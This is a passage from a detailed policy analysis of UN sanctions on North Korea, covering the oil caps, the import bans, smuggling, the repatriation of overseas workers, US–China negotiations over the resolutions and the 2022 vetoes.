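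One reason for sparing the pipeline was that a long stoppage could ruin it. Its oil comes from the Daqing field in north-east China and contains a lot of wax, which hardens when the oil gets cold or flows too slowly. The operator's engineers wrote in 2011 that they could safely stop the flow for eight hours at most, according to Pipeline Technology Journal's *30 km Friendship Pipeline a Bone of Contention*.

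The risk of wax clogging the pipeline is a good reason not to shut it, but a weaker reason to keep supply at the old level. Daily NK, a news site in Seoul, reports that China reduced the flow as a warning after each nuclear test, and that after UN sanctions tightened, China sent just enough oil to prevent clogging. If so, China could have accepted a lower cap without losing the pipeline.

The political reasons probably mattered more. Von Hippel told the South China Morning Post that China feared a breakdown of North Korean society, which would send refugees across the border. Justin Hastings, a specialist in Chinese trade with North Korea, said that China would gain leverage if it became almost the only legal supplier of crude. In December 2017 the United States again asked for lower limits on crude and refined products, and again had to compromise with China, according to Security Council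 Report.

Russia also opposed an embargo, although it exported little crude to North Korea. President Vladimir Putin put the amount at about 40,000 tonnes a year. He told South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, that cutting off oil would harm ordinary people, "like in hospitals", according to a South Korean official quoted by Fortune (2017).

### What analysts expected from an embargo

A few days before the September vote, Hayes and von Hippel (2017), in *Sanctions on North Korean Oil Imports*, estimated what would happen if China and Russia cut off some or all of the country's oil. They estimated that the military used about a third of the oil, and thought it had stockpiled enough for at least a year of routine activity or about a month of war. An embargo would therefore do little at first to the army, and even less to the nuclear and missile programmes.

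Civilians would have to adjust much sooner. Hayes and von Hippel listed seven ways to save or replace oil, together equivalent to 3.7 million barrels of crude a year. The government could, for instance, ration petrol for private cars, cut off diesel to half the users of generators, and run more old trucks on gas made from wood or coal. These measures could easily make up for the September limit, which cut 2.5 million barrels from the American baseline, but would fall slightly short of the December limit, which raised the cut to 4 million.

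Heating was an easier problem than farming, because coal could replace much of the heavy fuel oil that North Korea burned for heat. None of the seven measures applied to farm fuel, but Hayes and von Hippel still expected farmers to have less diesel for pumping water into rice paddies, processing crops and getting food to market before it spoiled. They also expected people to cut down more trees to fuel trucks, which would lead to erosion, floods and smaller harvests. They thought North Koreans would respond to the shortages by walking, pushing buses and going without light, but would not rebel.

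By contrast, Wang Peng, a Korea expert at China's Charhar Institute, told AFP that the armed forces and weapons programmes took most or all of the pipeline's crude. If he was right, a ban on crude would have affected the army more directly, though the army could still have taken refined fuel from civilians. Hayes and von Hippel described their own estimates as very rough, so the figures on all sides for how soldiers and civilians divided the oil were largely guesswork.

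Some supporters of an oil embargo accepted that it would not directly stop the weapons programmes, but hoped it would destabilise the regime. Zhao (2017), in *Why an Oil Embargo Won't Stop North Korea*, considered this dangerous because he thought a government facing collapse was more likely to take greater military risks than to back down. Von Hippel and Hayes objected even to the milder limits of September. They argued that North Korea would respond by investing in substitutes for oil, so a later threat to cut supplies would carry less weight in negotiations.

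### Machinery, vehicles and metals

The Council imposed the broadest import ban in paragraph 7 of Resolution 2397, which prohibits all states from supplying North Korea with industrial machinery, transport vehicles, iron, steel and other metals. According to the US Mission to the United Nations, these goods made up about 30 per cent of North Korea's imports in 2016 and were worth nearly $1.2 billion. That is more than four times the $264 million the Mission gave as the value of the exports banned in the same resolution.

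The ban applies to every chapter of the Harmonized System from 72 to 89. These chapters include machine tools and lorries, but also water pumps, ploughs, sewing machines, tractors, bicycles, shovels and nails. Chapters 84 and 85, which the resolution cites for "industrial machinery", also contain refrigerators and solar cells, so a customs officer who goes by the codes has to stop those too. Hayes and von Hippel had expected solar panels to help replace kerosene lamps.

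As with coal, a full ban on machinery was easier to enforce. Under the older dual-use lists, an officer had to judge whether a particular pump or machine tool was good enough for weapons work. The drawback is that a farm or a textile mill faces the same ban as a missile factory.

The paragraph makes only one exception, for spare parts that keep North Korea's civilian passenger aircraft safe. Mines, power stations and farms could not legally import replacement machine parts. The paragraph has no livelihood exemption, and it gave suppliers no time to finish existing contracts, although the export ban just before it allowed 30 days. Any other exception required the Committee to use its general power to grant exemptions case by case.

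### How North Korea got round the oil cap

Smugglers moved oil mainly by transferring it between ships at sea, as they also did with coal. The Council banned such transfers with North Korean ships in September 2017. In December it ordered states to seize ships in their ports that they had reasonable grounds to suspect of smuggling, and allowed them to seize such ships in their territorial waters. But on the high seas, inspectors still needed the consent of the state whose flag the ship flew. The United States had proposed letting inspectors use force against blacklisted ships, but dropped this along with its proposal for a full oil embargo.

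OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, counted 24 North Korean tankers capable of ship-to-ship transfers. The UN Panel of Experts described a multimillion-dollar business run through brokers and ship charterers. Some oil suppliers and trading companies did not know where their fuel was going.

In July 2018, the United States told the 1718 Committee that North Korea had already exceeded that year's limit, and asked it to halt all further sales. American officials had counted 89 port calls by North Korean tankers between January and May, but did not know how much fuel each ship carried. The National Interest's *Maximum Pressure RIP* gives a total of 1,367,628 barrels if the tankers were about 90 per cent full, which implies a combined capacity of about 1.52 million barrels. Newsweek Pakistan's *Confidential U.S. report accuses Pyongyang of violating sanctions with illegal oil imports* gives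 a minimum of 759,793 barrels, which is half that capacity and so evidently assumes half-full ships.

Even if the tankers were only a third full, they would have delivered a total of just over 500,000 barrels, RFE/RL reported from the American documents. Russia and China had also declared legal sales of some 14,000 tons, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US accuses North Korea of breaching UN sanctions*. Including those sales, which come to roughly 110,000 barrels, tankers about a quarter full would have broken the limit.

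Russia asked for more information on every transfer, and China supported the request. Together they put a hold of at least six months on the American proposal, which blocked it because the Committee works by consensus. The request was reasonable, since the estimate assumed that all 89 port calls delivered smuggled fuel. But uncertainty about how full the ships were did not help Russia's case much, because each ship had to carry only a little for the total to exceed the limit.

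The dispute exposed a weakness in the cap, because the warnings and the order to stop selling depend on the sales that states report, which exclude smuggled oil. For 2021, fifty countries estimated that North Korea had imported at least 525,000 barrels of refined oil, according to NK Pro's *50 countries say North Korea exceeded its annual cap on oil imports*. The official total was just over 38,000 barrels, less than 8 per cent of the limit and far too low to trigger the first warning.

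More countries joined the complaints each time, without changing the result:

- In 2020, 43 states complained about smuggled fuel. The Panel counted 56 shipments from January to May, and North Korea may have passed the yearly limit by the end of January, according to NK News' *North Korea may have exceeded its yearly fuel cap*.
- In 2022, nearly 800,000 barrels reached the port of Nampo in eight months, according to Global Trade Review's *North Korea scaling up vessel acquisition to dodge fuel import cap*. Evidence came from 52 states. North Korea was also rapidly acquiring more ships, although Resolution 2397 bans their sale to it.
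- In 2023, 55 states counted at least 87 deliveries by mid-September, amounting to as much as 1.5 million barrels, according to NK News' *North Korea breached oil import cap, smuggling up to 1.5M barrels* (2024). China and Russia disputed this too.

By then North Korea had probably exceeded the limit six years in a row, according to 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024). The United States had tried to lower the limit to 375,000 barrels in 2022 but failed because Russia and China opposed it.

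In 2024 the United States accused Russia itself of breaking the cap. The White House said Russia was shipping refined oil to North Korea from Port Vostochny, on its Pacific coast (Hydrocarbon Processing, *U.S. White House*, 2024). An American official quoted in Holland's *Russia Shipping Oil to North Korea Above UN Mandated Levels* (2024) said Russia had delivered more than 165,000 barrels in March alone, a third of the yearly limit. Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel that same month.

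The Korea Times reported that South Korea's National Intelligence Service estimates North Korea's 2025 imports of refined oil from China and Russia at more than seven times the limit. That is over 3.5 million barrels, or almost 80 per cent of the American estimate for 2016. The opposition lawmaker who released the figure did not explain how the agency had reached it. Johnson's radar images show growing traffic near Nampo's oil terminal, which gives the estimate some support.

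## Sending overseas workers home

North Korea also earned foreign currency by sending workers abroad. They cut timber in Siberia, sewed clothes in Chinese factories and built hotels in Qatar, and their government took most of the pay. Bans on goods did not cover this labour, so the Council addressed it separately in three of its 2017 resolutions.

### Who kept the wages

A foreign employer usually pays a North Korean company rather than the workers. Kim (2025), in *Exporting labour, importing risk*, interviewed ten people who had worked in Russia at various times between 2007 and 2021 and later defected. They described a monthly quota that each worker owed the state. Managers deducted the quota and other charges and gave the workers what remained. Anyone who fell short, even through injury, carried the debt into the next month. Some workers bribed their site managers to let them take private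 jobs.

In 2017, North Korean workers in Russia had to hand over a quota of $500 to $900 a month, and the average worker kept $150 to $300 after living expenses. These figures come from the Carnegie Endowment's *The Real Story of North Korean Labor Camps in Russia* (2017), an article by Andrei Lankov, a professor at Kookmin University in Seoul. Lankov put the number of North Korean workers in Russia at about 30,000. At those rates, they would have handed over between $180 million and $324 million a year, though managers and security agents pocketed some of it. The sum was smaller than the official estimates for coal or textiles, but the government didn't have to run mines or buy cloth to earn it.

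Worldwide totals are much less certain. If China already employed more North Koreans than Russia did, as it does now, at least 60,000 must have been abroad in 2017. In March 2024 the Panel of Experts estimated that 100,000 were working in 40 countries, and Kim cites an upper limit of 420,000 based on an interview. Both figures date from years after the Council ordered all the workers home.

### From a freeze to an order to leave

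Resolution 2371 barred states from increasing the total number of work permits they gave North Koreans, according to UN News' *UN Security Council toughens sanctions on DPR Korea over ballistic missile launches*. A state could still replace a worker who left.

Five weeks later, the Council told states to stop issuing the permits, with two exceptions set out in paragraph 17 of its *Resolution 2375 (2017)*. The 1718 Committee could approve a job in advance if it was necessary for humanitarian aid, denuclearisation or another purpose consistent with the resolutions. The ban also did not apply where the parties had already finalised a written contract, so people already abroad could finish their terms. Workers stay for up to three years at a time, according to the US State Department's *2020 Trafficking in Persons Report*, so most of them would have gone home by the end of 2020 if nobody had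 extended a contract.

The Council had earlier let existing contracts run out, but paragraph 8 of Resolution 2397 required states to send home all North Koreans earning income in their jurisdiction, along with the government minders who watched over them, by 22 December 2019. The first draft had allowed 12 months, and the Council doubled this to 24 in what Reuters called a last-minute change. The later deadline fell only about a year before most of the old contracts would have ended anyway, so the change removed much of the order's effect on North Korea's income.

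The Council still required states to report on their progress at the halfway point. By 22 March 2019, 15 months after the vote, they had to report how many workers they had sent back in the first 12 months and, if it was less than half, explain why. Final reports were due on 22 March 2020, 27 months after the vote.

States did not have to expel their own nationals, or anyone they could not send back under national or international law, including refugee and human rights law. The paragraph is also subject to the agreements that protect the UN's headquarters and the people accredited to it.

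The wording of the repatriation order mattered more than its deadline. Resolutions 2371 and 2375 restricted work permits, so a government could comply on paper by admitting North Koreans on another kind of visa. Paragraph 8 of Resolution 2397 covers any North Korean "earning income" abroad, whatever visa they hold.

### What states reported

By July 2020, only about 40 states had submitted final reports, and fewer than 50 had submitted midterm ones, according to the UN Panel of Experts. Many reports gave no numbers. About ten states said only that they had revoked work permits, or that no North Koreans could be earning money because none had a permit.

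Most of the published numbers were small. Vietnam had sent back 51 of its 94 North Korean workers by early 2019, NK News reported. Poland announced in December 2019 that it had none left, according to NK News' *Poland says its North Korean workers have all gone home*. Angola ended a health-care agreement and sent home 296 people, including doctors and their families, between November 2019 and February 2020.

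China and Russia mattered far more. China's report was not published, but China told the Panel that every North Korean's employment contract had expired by the deadline. Russia had once issued tens of thousands of work visas to North Koreans but had stopped issuing any by 2020, according to 38 North's *Beyond the Blanket Ban* (2025).

Russia and Vietnam said they could not finish sending workers home because North Korea had closed its border to keep out COVID-19. The closure did strand workers, but it came in late January 2020, a month after all of them should have left.

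Even states that wanted to comply sometimes lacked the legal power to send workers home. Italy questioned whether European Union or Italian law allowed it to expel two North Korean footballers. One of them, Han Kwang Song, moved from Juventus to a club in Qatar in January 2020, on a five-year contract worth €4.31 million. The Panel contacted both governments as soon as the clubs announced the transfer, but Han was still playing in Qatar that July. Estonia, by contrast, changed its law so that it could refuse residence permits on the basis of international sanctions.

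### Students who do not study

As Russia phased out work visas for North Koreans, it gave them many more student visas: 41 in 2017, 3,124 in 2018 and 10,876 in 2019. In February 2020, weeks after the deadline, Russia passed a law allowing full-time students at accredited universities to work without a permit.

The Database Center for North Korean Human Rights (NKDB), a research group, found that these "students" worked full time and never went to campus. 38 North reports that brokers match building contractors with universities, which charge inflated tuition fees and invent enrolment records, and that police officers take bribes to accept papers describing full-time jobs as part-time apprenticeships. One in five of the workers NKDB interviewed had entered on a visa valid for up to 90 days and then stayed on by borrowing someone else's student visa.

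The Panel found signs of similar methods in China. One government told it that 15 computer programmers had moved there from Cambodia in January 2020, very likely posing as students or trainees. The Panel also had information that in March 2020 about 500 North Koreans were still working at a clothing factory in Hunchun, near the border, although two of its experts considered part of the evidence speculative.

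Russia's system has grown far beyond its 2019 level. The Lowy Institute's *North Korea's overseas workers fund the regime* cites an NK News count of more than 36,000 Russian visas for North Koreans in 2025, almost all for education. Some recipients may be real students, and one person can receive more than one visa in a year. But a student visa does not make the work legal under Resolution 2397, and 36,000 is more than Lankov's estimate of the North Korean workforce in Russia in 2017.

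### The estimates of 2026

*The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026) contains the most detailed recent figures. It was published by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven states that has reported on breaches since the Panel closed.

| Date | Place | Workers | Yearly earnings for the state | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
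| 2017 | Russia | 30,000 | $180–324 million, calculated from the quota | Carnegie Endowment |
| March 2024 | 40 countries | 100,000 | $500 million, without IT workers | Panel of Experts, cited by 38 North |
| End of 2025 | Russia | 15,000–30,000 | No separate figure | MSMT |
| 2026 | China | 20,000–70,000 | No separate figure | MSMT |
| 2025–2026 | At least 17 countries | 35,600–101,280 | $450–800 million in 2025 | MSMT |

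The highest estimate of the number of workers is nearly three times the lowest, and about three quarters of the gap comes from uncertainty about how many are in China. The MSMT reports that 10,000 to 20,000 workers left China between 2023 and 2025, and that about 10,000 new ones arrived between January 2025 and January 2026.

The earnings are hard to reconcile with the wages in the same report. The MSMT puts the average worker's wages in Russia at $7,500 a year, and estimates that monthly pay there can be up to five times pay in China. Even if every worker earned the Russian average, 35,600 workers would earn only $267 million and 101,280 would earn $760 million, before keeping any of it for themselves. The most likely explanation is that the total includes IT workers, who can earn up to $10,000 a month. The Panel left IT workers out of its $500 million total, so the difference between the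 two totals does not show that earnings have grown.

The widely reported claim that as many as 25,000 North Koreans may be working in Russian drone production needs similar caution. Meduza's *Up to 25,000 North Koreans may be making military drones in Russia* (2026) attributes the finding to the MSMT. That would be most of the North Koreans in Russia even on the highest estimate, yet many are known to work in construction, farming and logging.

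The eleven states behind the MSMT all support the sanctions, and their report relies on their own governments' information as well as public sources. They have an interest in showing that the trade is large, but their lowest estimate is about a third of the Panel's 100,000, so they don't seem to have inflated the low end. They also gave 35 countries advance notice and printed replies that contained new information. Hou (2026), in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*, reports that North Korea called the MSMT a "ghost group". But it defended its overseas labour as legitimate economic cooperation, which doesn't amount to denying that the workers are there.

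By these figures, Russia has at least half as many North Korean workers as it did in 2017, and possibly just as many. The order to send workers home has therefore had much less effect than the export bans, which cut recorded exports by more than 90%. Even the low estimate of labour income is nearly twice what North Korea officially earned from exports in 2018. A host government that wants to keep its North Korean workers has little need for smuggling, because it controls their visas and the inspectors who visit their worksites.

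### Forced labour, or work worth a bribe?

The Council justified the order on the grounds that the workers earned money for the weapons programmes. Supporters also present the order as a way to end forced labour, although paragraph 8 contains nothing about pay, hours or confiscated passports.

The evidence of exploitation is strong. The legal group Global Rights Compliance interviewed 21 North Koreans on building sites in three Russian cities. According to the summary in Human Rights Watch's *North Korea’s Forced Labor Reaching EU Supply Chains* (2026), they worked 12 to 16 hours a day, up to 364 days a year, without their passports. The state typically took $600 of their roughly $800 monthly wages, and further deductions followed. The International Labour Organization defines forced labour as work that people do involuntarily and under threat of a penalty. Kim thinks this definition fits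 because the workers owed compulsory quotas and faced threats against their families.

Lankov had objected to that label in July 2017, a month before the first restrictions. North Koreans were paying bribes of $500 to $700 for a job in Russia, and smaller ones for jobs in China or the Middle East. A man who earned $50 to $70 a month at home could return from Russia after two or three years with $4,000 to $6,000, enough to buy a small shop. Lankov argued that people who pay to get a job are not slaves, and that sending them home would leave them with worse work and less money. Kim's interviews support part of this. To get on the list, one worker spent more than a year making furniture for an official. Another bought an apartment after a first posting.

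But a bribe shows only that people want the job as they have heard it described. One of Kim's interviewees learned what the quota was only after starting work in Russia, and then regretted coming. Lankov reports that most returning workers hoped to go abroad again, which is better evidence because they knew the terms by then. Kim's sample is probably skewed toward dissatisfied workers, since all ten people in it were unhappy enough to defect.

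I think both sides can be right, because work can meet the legal definition of forced labour and still be the best option a person has.

 

Whether the order to send workers home helped them therefore depends on what happened to them afterwards. Those who left Poland or Angola no longer had to meet the quota, but they lost their income and returned to a country where the state also assigns jobs.

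Work in Russia continued, apparently on worse terms. NKDB's interviewees in construction took home about $200 a month. Other workers told the BBC that they received $100 to $200, and only after returning home, according to The Moscow Times (2025). These amounts are near the bottom of Lankov's range for 2017, before adjusting for inflation. 38 North argues that the cost of evading the sanctions, from tuition fees to police bribes, comes out of the workers' wages. Three of Kim's interviewees also described tighter restrictions on movement and harsher punishments after the sanctions. The pandemic and Russia's wartime demand for labour changed conditions in the same years, so the sanctions may not be the main cause. But the sanctions gave employers and officials a reason to hide the workers, which makes abuse harder to detect.

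38 North proposes replacing the ban with conditional permission to work. Employers would pay the full value of a contract into an account run by the UN, and workers would draw their wages with debit cards, so managers could not take a cut first. North Korea would collect an income tax afterwards and let outside auditors check that it did not spend the money on weapons. The plan would protect workers better than the ban does, but North Korea and Russia would both have to agree. North Korea now keeps 80 to 90 per cent of the wages and Russia gets cheap labour, without audits, so neither has much reason to accept.

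## Why each round went further than the last

The Council banned most of North Korea's trade step by step, and none of the five resolutions contains a plan for doing so. Four causes led it to go further each time. Each new test seemed to require a stronger response than the last, and the Council had promised one. Traders used the exemptions so heavily that the only sure way to close them was to ban the whole trade. Money is interchangeable, so diplomats could argue that almost any export paid for weapons. And China, which bought nearly everything North Korea sold, voted for every step. The other three causes were still present in May 2022, but China and Russia vetoed the next round and the sanctions stopped widening.

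### The Council's promises

When the Council adopted Resolution 2270, Spain's ambassador said that members had "no other choice" (UN Security Council, *7638th meeting*, 2016). Three years earlier, in Resolution 2094, the Council had declared its determination to take further significant measures after another test or launch, so it now had to do so.

In paragraph 28 of Resolution 2397, Council members made the promise much more specific by agreeing in advance which product they would restrict next. Under that paragraph, if North Korea tests another nuclear device, or launches a missile that can reach intercontinental range or help it develop one that can, the Council "will take action to restrict further the export to the DPRK of petroleum".

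They made no matching promise to ease the sanctions. The same paragraph says only that the Council is prepared to suspend or lift measures in light of North Korea's compliance. In March 2016 Venezuela had asked for clear benchmarks for lifting the sanctions, but Resolution 2397 still had none. After the votes of 2006 and 2009, China's ambassadors stressed that the Council should suspend or lift sanctions once North Korea complied, but Su and Saalman report that China no longer raised this from 2013 on. Lifting a ban also takes a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto, so the sanctions could stay in place or grow but could hardly be reduced.

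The promises explain the timing of the sanctions better than their content. North Korea carried out an estimated 20 missile tests in 2016, but the Council imposed sectoral sanctions only after nuclear tests and long-range launches. In June 2017 the Council responded to a series of other missile tests with Resolution 2356, which only added names to the blacklist. A longer blacklist could also have counted as "further significant measures" in March 2016, so the promise alone did not oblige the Council to ban coal.

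### Closing the exemptions

Samantha Power, the American ambassador in 2016, told the Council that the drafters had studied how North Korea exploited gaps in the earlier sanctions and had filled them "one by one". Coal is the clearest case. The Council first allowed exports under a livelihood exemption, then capped them, and finally banned them. In *A Chinese Perspective on the Impact of Sanctions*, the Chinese scholar Cheng writes that the cap and its monthly reports were meant to close the livelihood loophole, which South Korean and American experts suspected Chinese companies of abusing.

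This explanation works less well for August 2017. China had stopped importing North Korean coal six months before the full ban, so the ban did not close a loophole that anyone was openly using. The blog freekorea.us, which argues for tougher sanctions, joked in *UNSCR 2371* that China could now cheat on a complete ban instead of a cap. Iron fits better, because it had kept its uncapped exemption until then. Seafood and textiles don't fit, because the Council had never restricted them and so had no exemption to close.

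The first American draft of Resolution 2375 would have ended the exemption for coal shipped through Rajin. The final draft kept it, apparently as a concession to China and Russia, according to Security Council Report. The Council could close an exemption only if no permanent member insisted on keeping it.

### Any export can pay for a missile

Power justified the first coal ban by citing North Korea's export earnings, about $1 billion a year from coal and at least $200 million from iron ore. The same argument applies to any export, since money from seafood or textiles can also buy missile parts.

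The Council was slow to put the general principle in writing. In the preamble to Resolution 2371, it linked no trade except arms sales to weapons funding. Four months later, in the preamble to Resolution 2397, it acknowledged that the proceeds of trade in "sectoral goods, including but not limited to" coal, textiles, seafood and various metals contribute to the nuclear and missile programmes, as do the wages of workers abroad. It had already banned every product on that list. The principle looks more like a justification for the bans than a cause of them, although the words "but not limited to" would have covered whatever North Korea still exported.

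The fact that money is interchangeable weakened the case for sparing any particular export once the Council had decided to go further. It doesn't explain that decision, because money was just as interchangeable in 2006, when the Council left coal alone. It also doesn't explain the restrictions on oil and machinery, which North Korea buys rather than sells.

Rüdiger Frank, an economist at the University of Vienna, suspects a different motive. In an essay in *The Impact of Sanctions on North Korea* (Keough, Szalwinski and colleagues, 2018), he argues that Western governments wanted to influence the mood of the population. With less foreign currency, North Korea can import less food and fewer consumer goods, and the resulting discontent might force the government to change its policy. Council members denied having this aim, and Spain's ambassador said the sanctions were meant to affect the elites,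 not the citizens. Either aim would lead to the same export bans, so we can't tell from the bans which one the drafters had.

### How the United States and China settled the texts

The United States wrote the drafts and usually settled them with China before most of the Council saw them. The two governments discussed Resolution 2371 for several weeks, while the other members got the draft the day before the vote, and Russia, with some support, complained about the process, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK Sanctions Resolution Vote* (2017).

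By Cheng's account, in early 2016 the United States wanted the harshest possible sanctions on North Korea's economy, with no exceptions. China accepted sanctions aimed precisely at some sectors but feared that anything broader would bring down the government in Pyongyang. Chinese companies would also bear most of the cost if trade stopped suddenly. The two governments agreed on the livelihood exemption as a compromise.

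After the fifth nuclear test, China could have agreed to restrict tourism, overseas labour or clothing, or to cap several exports. It accepted a cap on coal alone and the ban on four metals. Cheng calls the result moderate. Su and Saalman infer what China had refused from the sanctions the United States imposed alone two days after the vote, which covered North Korean finance, energy, transport and labour exports. The inference is reasonable because the Council turned to labour and energy the following year.

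Earlier resolutions had taken weeks or months to negotiate, but the Trump administration demanded a vote on Resolution 2375 within six days, the South China Morning Post reported. Besides the oil embargo, the US draft contained a textile ban and an asset freeze and travel ban on Kim Jong Un himself, according to Fox Business' *U.N. Resolution Proposed by U.S. Would Sanction Kim, Cut Oil Supplies*. The final text kept the textile ban but left Kim off the list. The Council had avoided the long talks among the permanent members that usually delayed its response, according to 38 North's *UNSCR 2375* (2017). The extreme opening draft may have helped the Council agree quickly, since a ban on one of North Korea's largest exports looked mild beside a total oil embargo.

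In December 2017 the United States gave way on oil and on the deadline for sending workers home. Its final draft set that deadline at 12 months, already longer than it had first proposed. The draft would also have blacklisted 19 people, but the resolution lists only 16, including 14 representatives of North Korean banks abroad.

| Resolution | What the United States wanted | What it gave up | What China accepted |
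| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2270 | Export bans without exceptions | Livelihood exemption for coal and iron | The principle of banning North Korea's main exports |
| 2321 | Probably measures on labour, energy and transport | Most of these | A cap on coal and a ban on four metals |
| 2375 | Oil embargo, sanctions on Kim, end of the Rajin exception | All three | A textile ban and the first general limits on oil |
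| 2397 | Deeper oil cuts and a faster return of workers | Lower oil limits, the 12-month deadline, three names | A tighter cap on refined oil, a machinery ban and the return of workers |

The United States often asked again for measures it had given up in the previous round. In 2016 the Council called on states to take more care over North Korean workers abroad, and in 2017 it ordered states to send them home. It tightened the limits on oil in the same way. China could win an exemption or a delay, but once it had accepted that a sector was a legitimate target, it was left arguing about amounts and dates.

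### What moved China

North Korea's tests did a lot to change China's position. Su and Saalman date the shift to the third nuclear test, in February 2013, just as Xi Jinping was taking power. That September, China published a 238-page list of dual-use goods that its companies could not export to North Korea, the first list of its kind. Cheng writes that the fifth test, in 2016, further weakened China's traditional opposition to harsh economic sanctions.

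Catherine Jones of the University of Warwick, writing in the same collection as Frank, finds that China had used sanctions mainly to signal disapproval and began seriously restricting North Korea's access to resources only after 2016. She suggests that China turned to coercion partly because it had lost its direct influence over Pyongyang.

American threats also had an effect, mostly on banks. Some Chinese experts told Su and Saalman that the big banks cut off North Korea because they feared US penalties. The Bank of China closed the account of North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank in May 2013. Smaller banks near the border carried on, and one in Hunchun handled 114 cash transactions with North Korea, worth about $102 million, between the end of 2013 and June 2015. In September 2016, during the talks on Resolution 2321, the United States and China both moved against Hongxiang, a trading company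 in the border city of Dandong suspected of helping the nuclear programme. There is little evidence beyond the timing that such threats changed China's votes as well as its banks' behaviour, and China had already accepted the first sectoral sanctions six months before the Hongxiang case.

China also feared a war on its border. In March 2016 its ambassador spoke of "the dark cloud of war" over the peninsula. In the summer of 2017 China and Russia proposed a "freeze for freeze", in which North Korea would stop its tests and the United States would stop its military exercises. If Beijing thought the United States might attack, more sanctions would have looked like the safer choice. But fear of war doesn't predict how China will vote, because in 2022 China gave the same fear as a reason for its veto.

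China strongly opposed the American plan to station THAAD, an anti-missile system, in South Korea. Although Cheng says the dispute made China less eager to enforce the sanctions, China still voted for Resolution 2321.

### The vetoes of May 2022

North Korea launched no intercontinental missiles for more than four years after November 2017. By the American count, it then launched 23 ballistic missiles between the start of 2022 and late May. Six of them were intercontinental, the kind of launch paragraph 28 had been written for.

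The United States announced a new resolution the day after a launch on 24 March 2022, and showed all Council members a draft on 12 April. China and Russia said at the first meeting that they would not support it. They wanted a presidential statement, which the Council adopts by consensus and imposes no sanctions, but they never circulated a text. They also skipped the last round of talks, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Yesterday’s Vote on a Sanctions Resolution* (2022).

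The first draft would have halved the oil limits. Some members objected that North Korea already received less oil than it needed under the cap, and that a deep cut might punish the population without affecting the weapons. The United States settled for a quarter. The final draft, which the UN filed as the UN Security Council's *United States of America* (2022), contained these measures among others:

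- a cut in the crude oil limit from 4 million to 3 million barrels a year, and in the refined oil limit from 500,000 to 375,000, both with a reference to paragraph 28;
- a ban on North Korean exports of mineral fuels, oils and waxes, and of clocks and watches;
- a ban on supplying North Korea with tobacco, and on buying its computer services;
- a clarification that the order to send workers home applied whatever visa they held.

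The cut in refined oil would have changed little, because declared sales were already far below the limit and smugglers ignored it. The crude limit, however, would have required China to send about a quarter less oil through its pipeline.

Thirteen members voted in favour on 26 May, and China and Russia voted against. The United States knew they would, but it considered inaction worse, one ambassador told reporters, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China, Russia Veto US Bid at UN to Punish North Korea*.

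At the UN Security Council's *9048th meeting* (2022), China and Russia argued that more sanctions would not bring North Korea back to talks and would hurt its people during a COVID-19 outbreak. China's ambassador said the oil cuts would "sever a lifeline" for North Koreans. He also blamed the United States for offering nothing in return for the steps North Korea took in 2018 to reduce tensions, and accused it of using the peninsula as a chess piece in its Indo-Pacific strategy. Russia's ambassador said the sanctions of 2016 and 2017 had mainly affected ordinary people.

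The humanitarian argument deserved consideration, and even Kenya, which voted for the draft, regretted the suffering that long sanctions caused. But it can't fully explain the vetoes, because China and Russia had voted for Resolution 2397, in which the Council noted that 41 per cent of North Koreans were undernourished. The outbreak and their complaint about the failed diplomacy of 2018 were new. Their relations with Washington had also become much worse, especially for Russia, which had invaded Ukraine three months earlier. China's long complaint about American alliances and weapons suggests that this rivalry mattered a great deal.

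The United States and Japan accused them of breaking the promise in paragraph 28. China replied that members should decide what kind of action to take through consultation, and that no single member could dictate it. This reply is hard to reconcile with the text, which specifies a restriction on petroleum that a presidential statement would not have imposed. But the paragraph sets no amount or deadline, and the UN Charter makes no exception to the veto for the Council's earlier promises.

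Under a rule adopted that April, China and Russia had to explain their vetoes to the General Assembly. Both defended them there in June, as DW's *In landmark UN meeting, China and Russia defend veto* (2022) reported. Their own draft from October 2021, which would have eased the sanctions, was not adopted either. The trade bans have not changed since the Council's decision in December 2017.

### Drift or "maximum pressure"?

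On a rival account, the United States had decided to squeeze the whole economy and used each test as an occasion to ask for more, so the Council did not drift. From the spring of 2017 the Trump administration called its North Korea policy "maximum pressure". The six-day deadline and the draft oil embargo of September 2017 fit this account well. So does Ambassador Haley's warning that "further defiance will invite further punishment and isolation", reported after the December vote in *U.N. Security Council Unanimously Tightens Sanctions Against North Korea* (Kelemen, 2017).

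Trump's policy can't have started the turn to sectoral sanctions, because the Council adopted the first two sectoral resolutions while Barack Obama was president. A stronger version of the explanation would be that the United States followed the same policy under both presidents. Power had already defended a "strategy of increasing multilateral pressure" in March 2016.

The early American drafts would help to show whether the later rounds followed a plan. If US diplomats asked for bans on textiles, oil and labour in early 2016 and China refused, then the Council later adopted in stages what they had wanted from the start. If they thought of each ban only after a new test, there was no such plan. The sanctions that the United States imposed alone in December 2016 are partial evidence for a plan, because they targeted labour and energy months before the Council did.

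The tests then stopped, however, and the Council added no sectoral sanctions between December 2017 and the vetoes. This is evidence against a plan to keep raising the pressure, since such a plan should not have needed new launches. The evidence is weaker than it looks because Trump was meeting Kim in 2018 and had his own reasons to hold off. Internal American papers from that year could show whether officials had prepared another round and shelved it because of the talks.

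From what is known now, the United States probably wanted much stronger sanctions from the start, but it could ask for them only after North Korean tests, and how much it got depended on China. The Trump administration's clearest contribution was to speed up the process.

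## What the sanctions did to output, trade and prices

The bans cut North Korea's legal exports from $1.77 billion in 2017 to $240 million in 2018, but reduced its imports much less. South Korea's central bank, the Bank of Korea, reported in *Gross Domestic Product Estimates for North Korea in 2018* (2019) that imports rose slightly in 2017, then fell by 31 per cent to $2.6 billion in 2018. Recorded imports of machinery fell by 97 per cent and those of vehicles by 99 per cent. But North Korea kept buying legal goods such as cloth, plastics and food, and its imports that year exceeded its exports by about $2.4 billion.

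The damage inside the country is much harder to measure because North Korea has not published regular national accounts since the 1960s, as Jones notes in *What to Make of North Korea's Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016*. In the most detailed attempt, Kim and colleagues estimate that the sanctions cut manufacturing output by 12.9 per cent and real income by 15.3 per cent.

### How exposed each county was

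Many things besides sanctions changed in North Korea between 2013 and 2019, so Kim and colleagues compared counties with one another. If the bans did harm, counties whose factories made banned goods should have lost more output than the rest.

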